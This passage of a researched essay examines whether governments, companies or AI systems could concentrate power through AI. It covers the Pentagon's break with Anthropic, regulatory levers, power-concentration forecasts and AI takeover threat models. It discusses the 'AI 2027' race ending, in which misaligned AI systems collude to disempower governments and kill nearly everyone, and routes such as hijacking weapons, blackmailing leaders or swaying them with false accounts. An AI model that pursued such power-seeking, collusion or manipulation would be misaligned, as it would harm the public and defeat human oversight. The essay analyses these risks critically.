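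In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader, Linch, replies that governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, fully or in part. The executive branch would then control what the models are trained to pursue and when companies may release them, which Linch also finds worrying. The argument holds only if a government recognises the danger while it can still enforce its orders. A dispute that began in January 2026 shows how far the US government will go against a company that refuses it.

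### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US Defense Department avoided relying on one supplier by giving contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But Anthropic's terms barred the department from putting Claude in charge of lethal weapons or using it for mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) discusses a law the government could have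 used to compel the company. Hegseth instead declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon was in effect running the finance ministry's switch-off test on a much larger scale. In August, it added Grok and ChatGPT to its AI portal alongside Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By 20 October, it had stopped using Claude, more than a month late (Qué!, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*).

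So the department could do without Anthropic, but it needed more than seven months and several comparable rivals. If Claude had been far ahead of every other model, as in Cotra's scenario, the department would have lost much more by leaving. The public record doesn't show how the change affected the quality of the military's work.

Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation, made under a different law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.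 The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

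Neither side got the other to give way. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the department as a customer and, by its own account, billions of dollars in business. It still completed a record share offering two months after the appeals ruling, but a smaller company might not have survived the same treatment. Other suppliers may have learned from the case not to ask for limits, which would give the department agenda power over contracts that nobody disputes.

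### Which government levers compel, and which only ask

A government has power as a customer and can also make rules, but the main federal agreement on AI safety is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed this agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

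The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. They are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". But the government is a large customer, and after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, companies might feel obliged to do what it asks. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

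California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Both laws mainly require disclosure. RAISE applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. Companies may therefore worry more about bad publicity after a reported incident than about the fine.

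Export controls have much more force. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even outside China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

| Lever | What it can compel | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon procurement | Removal of a product from military systems | The terms on which the company sells to others |
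| White House Accord | Nothing | Whether to keep its commitments on controls, audits and board reviews |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | How strict the framework is |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | How strict the framework is |
| Chip export rule | A licence for covered chips | How Chinese companies use chips they already own or make themselves |

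None of these levers requires a company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. With 56 Democratic senators, such a bill would need four Republican votes to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and then the president's signature.

### When the government controls the strongest AI

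The opposite worry is that a government could gain so much power from AI that courts, legislators and voters could no longer restrain it. 80,000 Hours warns that closer oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Nationalisation would make this easiest for officials, because those who ran the strongest models could also decide whose orders the models followed.

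Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is an example of a protection that could be lost. A government can lawfully collect a great deal about its citizens, such as public posts and data bought from brokers. Most people have been protected because no agency has enough staff to read it all. An AI system could read it, so permitting "any lawful use" may allow far more than legislators had in mind. A supplier's contract can rule out such uses before the legislature acts.

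A company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and citizens have reason to object if a private firm decides what their army may do. The refusal also works only if other suppliers refuse too. The Pentagon lost Claude and kept three other companies' models, so Anthropic's refusal limited its own part in any surveillance but could not prevent the surveillance.

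Courts provide a stronger check, and the San Francisco ruling shows that the executive can still lose. But the ruling came almost six months after the designation, and a government could do a lot with very capable AI in that time. Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it, whereas a citizen singled out by a secret system usually won't know and so can't sue.

State control might not keep companies out of power. 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which the United States, afraid of losing to China, puts all its AI projects under a council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block the company's merger with a rival, economic models prepared for the council predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence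 that this will happen, but it shows how a company could use agenda power to capture the body meant to control it, much as Stalin's control of the Politburo's papers helped him against his nominal superiors.

Some safeguards would work against both dangers. 80,000 Hours suggests contracts between AI companies and governments that give neither side too much influence, and data centres in democracies outside the United States. Those data centres would leave other governments with their own computing capacity if an American president or company tried to cut them off. They would also give those governments more power, which their courts and parliaments would have to restrain.

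### What spreads power and what concentrates it

Competition made it possible for the Pentagon to leave Anthropic, and it gives ordinary customers alternatives too. It could weaken if automated research lets one company get far ahead of the others. According to 80,000 Hours, it could also grow if progress comes to depend less on expensive initial training and more on computing power at the time of use, because more companies could then reach the frontier. But competition also gives companies that fear their rivals a reason to cut their safety work short.

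Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread power further because the developer cannot take them back. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

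An open model improves a customer's bargaining position even if it is weaker than the supplier's. Suppose the finance ministry could run an open model for £4 million a year and expects its poorer forecasts to cost another £3 million. Leaving aside the cost of switching, the ministry has no reason to pay its present supplier more than £7 million. If the supplier pulls so far ahead that worse decisions from using the open model would cost the ministry £50 million, the supplier can charge up to £54 million. Open models therefore protect customers as long as the gap between the models stays small, but in Cotra's scenario it becomes large. Open models also give criminals access to AI that no supplier can switch off.

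Downloading a model is of little use without chips to run it. Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The US export rule could thus preserve the American lead over China. By slowing Moonshot, a leading maker of open models, it could also leave customers everywhere more dependent on a few American companies.

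Chips also need buildings and electricity, so a planning officer's power to refuse a permit still matters. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that, after the ballot measures and the Democratic victories, short-term bans on new data centres could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity. Such bans would slow the whole industry, but they would slow newcomers more, because companies that have already built data centres could keep using them while newcomers waited for permits.

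## Scenarios and probability estimates

Courts, export rules and local bans on data centres might stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI, or might only delay it. The outcome is still unknown, so forecasters write scenarios and estimate probabilities.

A scenario is a detailed story of how something could happen. Writing one forces an author to fill in steps that a general claim leaves out. Someone who writes that an AI system "takes over the army" has to explain who connected it to the weapons and who refuels the aircraft. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even if it makes it easier to believe.

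A judgmental probability is a number for how likely someone thinks an event is. "Plausible" can mean 2% to one reader and 40% to another, so numbers help people see where they disagree. The success rate of coups can be measured from past cases, but an event that has never happened has no such record, so an estimate of its probability is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it.

### Control by fewer than 25 people

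*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user nonplus for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. It therefore leaves out AI systems that take power for themselves. If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that they hold and this outcome follows would be about 12%.

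Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two routes that account for the most risk, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its rulers would already control a state with few courts or legislators able to restrain them. They would still have to catch up, and China's shortage of advanced chips currently makes that hard.

The other large route is a partnership between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Each removes an obstacle for the other, since the company supplies obedient AI systems and the government doesn't stop the company. Courts, legislators and rival companies would still be obstacles. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a company may refuse such a partnership and that a government can then turn to the company's competitors.

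Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that a company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could block it. In Cotra's scenario, a government could lose that ability because its police and army rely on one company's AI.

A company might also try to avoid a confrontation by outgrowing the rest of the economy. 80,000 Hours considers a scenario in which a company or country keeps a monopoly on the best AI until it is richer than the rest of the world combined. Suppose a company starts with 1% of world output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else's grows by 3% a year. It would have more than half of world output after seven years and 99% after 14. Governments would therefore have several years to tax it, break it up or take it over. This delay is consistent with the low estimate for company leaders.

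The 23% is less precise than it looks. According to nonplus, the ranges around the estimates are wide, and the estimates mix gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. The figure also depends on the cut-off for the size of the ruling group. A group of 200 people would not count, even though it would shut out nearly everyone else.

### Taking weapons that already exist

Steckler, who doubts that online attacks are steps towards a takeover by force, considers the danger that the 23% leaves out. He says AI systems could gain military force by taking over existing weapons, building their own, or getting armies to stand down.

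As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, and people have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. AI systems could therefore take over an army only after it had reorganized to depend on them.

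AI would spread slowly through the U.S. military, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Steckler sorts the barriers into eight kinds and finds that a total war against a country like China would lower most of them.

| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Faster research, but some problems remain |
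| Military culture | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an ageing drone until 2025, although some units had left it behind on deployments | Much less resistance |
| Bureaucracy | A programme meant to field thousands of drones by August 2025 had delivered hundreds | Faster reviews |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | More political will |
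| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Largely remains |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter needed six more years of development and tests after its first flight | Much shorter tests, at least for cheap weapons |
| Integration | Units need new training, tactics, supply chains and ways to share airspace | Largely remains |
| Human oversight | Commanders have to approve the use of force | Faster approval, but people keep the authority |

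Even small changes can take the US military years. The Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, reports that the Pentagon has spent 18 months clearing barriers that it could remove without new laws. The Pentagon still lacks the policies, staff and infrastructure to adopt AI broadly.

Some adoption has been much faster, though. In summer 2025, a company with perhaps 15 employees won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone based on an Iranian design, and US forces were using it in combat within a year. The Pentagon has also cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74%. This may speed up adoption, but it leaves fewer people to detect unreliable weapons or software with hidden loyalties.

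AI systems could also influence the use of force without controlling any weapons. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the US military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. If 50 officers shared 5,000 targets during a 12-hour shift, each would have about seven minutes per target. A system that chose what they saw would have agenda power, even if people fired every weapon. But the Pentagon still had the power to take this work away from Claude, and it did so.

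Hacking becomes more useful as armies adopt AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that a company or country with a large advantage in cyberattacks could disable many military AI systems at once, or use them to stage a coup. An AI system with the same skills might do either on its own behalf. Networked autonomous drones might be vulnerable to this attack, though Steckler's helicopters would not be.

### Building weapons or making armies stand down

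AI systems that could not take an army's weapons might try to make their own. They could build automated factories, take over existing ones or persuade people to do the work. They would face some of the same industrial problems as the Pentagon. Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's commercial drones, and some electronic parts for ships' motors have only two or three suppliers worldwide.

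A force that used drones at Ukraine's rate of about 9,000 a day would need more than three million a year. Kaveh (2026), a physicist, argues in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that greater intelligence would not remove such physical limits. Kaveh says writers of takeover scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough attacker can hack. Moving material around the world takes time, and someone is likely to notice preparations for a coordinated global attack.

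Cheap weapons weaken this objection somewhat. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 a drone, and a study found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An AI force would also need fewer weapons if it aimed only to protect a few data centres and power stations, or if it had help from a human ally. It would still have to defend its factories, which are much harder to hide or copy than software.

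AI systems wouldn't need factories if they could get armies to stand down. They could threaten, blackmail or persuade leaders to give the order, or gain control of something so dangerous that nobody dared to resist, such as nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders won't hand over nuclear decisions. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", so an elected leader who proposed doing so could expect to lose office. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

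An AI system could influence a decision even when a human makes it. A leader who would never let an AI system launch a missile might still act on its account of what an enemy is doing. The persuasion experiments did not test heads of state or generals, who have advisers and can check a claim with allies.

An order to stand down might also be easier to enforce than an order to attack. Berlin's officials defeated Kapp by doing nothing, and Yoon's soldiers helped parliament by moving slowly, but soldiers who wanted to resist an order to stand down would have to fight without authority. The route Steckler describes requires soldiers to comply, and Singh's theory suggests that they would if each expected the others to.

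### Rapid adoption in *AI 2027*

All these barriers would be lower if governments wanted to remove them, as they do in the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during 2027 while the United States and China race each other. The scenario has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they keep racing. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

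In the race ending, AI systems run both countries' armed forces. As Cotra explains, the two sets of systems have goals that conflict with what people intended, and they cooperate to disempower both governments. A combined system, Consensus-1, then kills nearly everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

In this scenario, each government gives the AI systems weapons because it fears the other, so the systems don't have to steal an army or hide an arsenal. Cotra expects rivalry between armies to create similar pressure in reality. Kaveh's point about detection is weaker here because the systems could prepare in the open with official approval.

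The scenario's timeline is a bigger problem. It allows about three years between the automation of AI research and the takeover. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and the first ones arrived 15 months later, although the aircraft already existed and Ukraine was fighting for its survival. Governments and AI systems would have to work far faster than that to rebuild two armed forces around AI in three years.

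The AI 2027 authors have revised their expectations several times. They have since explained that when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

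Their forecasts then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system that a company would value more than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again in August.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

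Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

These revisions mostly concern AI research. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, but that would not include physical work such as loading a drone onto its catapult. Evidence that the first half of *AI 2027* was roughly right therefore gives only limited support to the second half, in which armies hand over their weapons to AI and factories multiply.

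### Forecasters' records

Faster research would still matter to Steckler's argument, because it would give people less time to react. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

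This is a reason to distrust forecasts that rely on slow technical progress. It is weaker evidence about who will gain power, because predicting a test score is different from predicting what a general or a president will do. Company leaders also have a commercial interest in making progress sound fast, although their predictions have mostly been right so far.

A single outcome will hardly show whether the 23% forecast was right. If another forecaster says 2% and no small group ever gains control, that outcome had a 77% chance under the 23% forecast and a 98% chance under the 2% forecast. It would therefore favour the 2% forecast by only about 1.3 to 1.

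Surveys provide more opinions, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Others answered the same question about only one cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, and their median was higher, at 10%.

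Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The respondents were different people, but the gap suggests that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A vivid scenario could have the same effect. The survey is three years old. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, so it gives no separate figure for a loss of power that people survive.

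### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Steckler argues that each obstacle to a takeover may look surmountable by itself, but that AI systems would have to overcome all of them. He gives no numbers, so suppose a takeover needs five steps:

- AI systems have goals that lead them to seek military force.
- Armies give them control of important weapons.
- Robots or human helpers keep those weapons supplied and repaired.
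- Warning signs don't lead governments to stop them.
- The armed forces that remain under human control fail to defeat them.

If a scenario requires five independent steps, each with a 60% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even if each step is more likely than not.

People who worry about a takeover can reply that it could happen by several routes. If each of three independent routes has an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. Nonplus's similar figure of 23% concerns people who use obedient AI and is based on different routes.

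The most doubtful assumption in both calculations is that the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progresses extremely fast and governments rush to adopt it. If that happens, each step has a 90% chance of succeeding, and if not, each has a 30% chance. Each step's average chance is still 60%, but the steps now tend to succeed or fail together.

| Assumption | One route of five steps | At least one of three such routes |
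|---|---|---|
| All steps independent | 8% | 22% |
| Steps share a common cause | 30% | 47% |

With a common cause, a single route succeeds almost four times as often. Having several routes helps less, because they tend to fail together. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each would give about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 47% here. The company routes in nonplus's estimate share such an obstacle, since the same government could block all of them.

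The result also depends on how the steps are chosen. A sceptic who split each of the five into two and gave every part 60% would get a chance of 0.6%. To avoid an artificially low result, a forecaster should estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. If armies have given AI systems control of important weapons, for example, they have probably also begun to automate supply and repair.

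Steckler's conclusion depends on the obstacles needing separate solutions and on people having enough time to respond to warnings. In *AI 2027*, very capable AI and the rivalry between the United States and China could remove many obstacles at once. The Carnegie study partly supports this scenario, finding that a total war would lower most of the barriers together. But a common cause can also prevent a takeover. For example, a serious accident with an autonomous weapon could make armies limit what they hand over to AI, test their systems more carefully and watch for further signs of trouble.

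In Ukraine, the closest thing to a test case, several barriers fell together. Under threat of defeat, the country's leaders overcame their doubts about cheap drones and cut the time to test and approve one from a year or two to as little as two weeks. But every drone still needed at least one human pilot, and Steckler reports that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. If an army began using thousands of armed drones without pilots and let AI systems choose their targets, one of Steckler's most important barriers would also have fallen.
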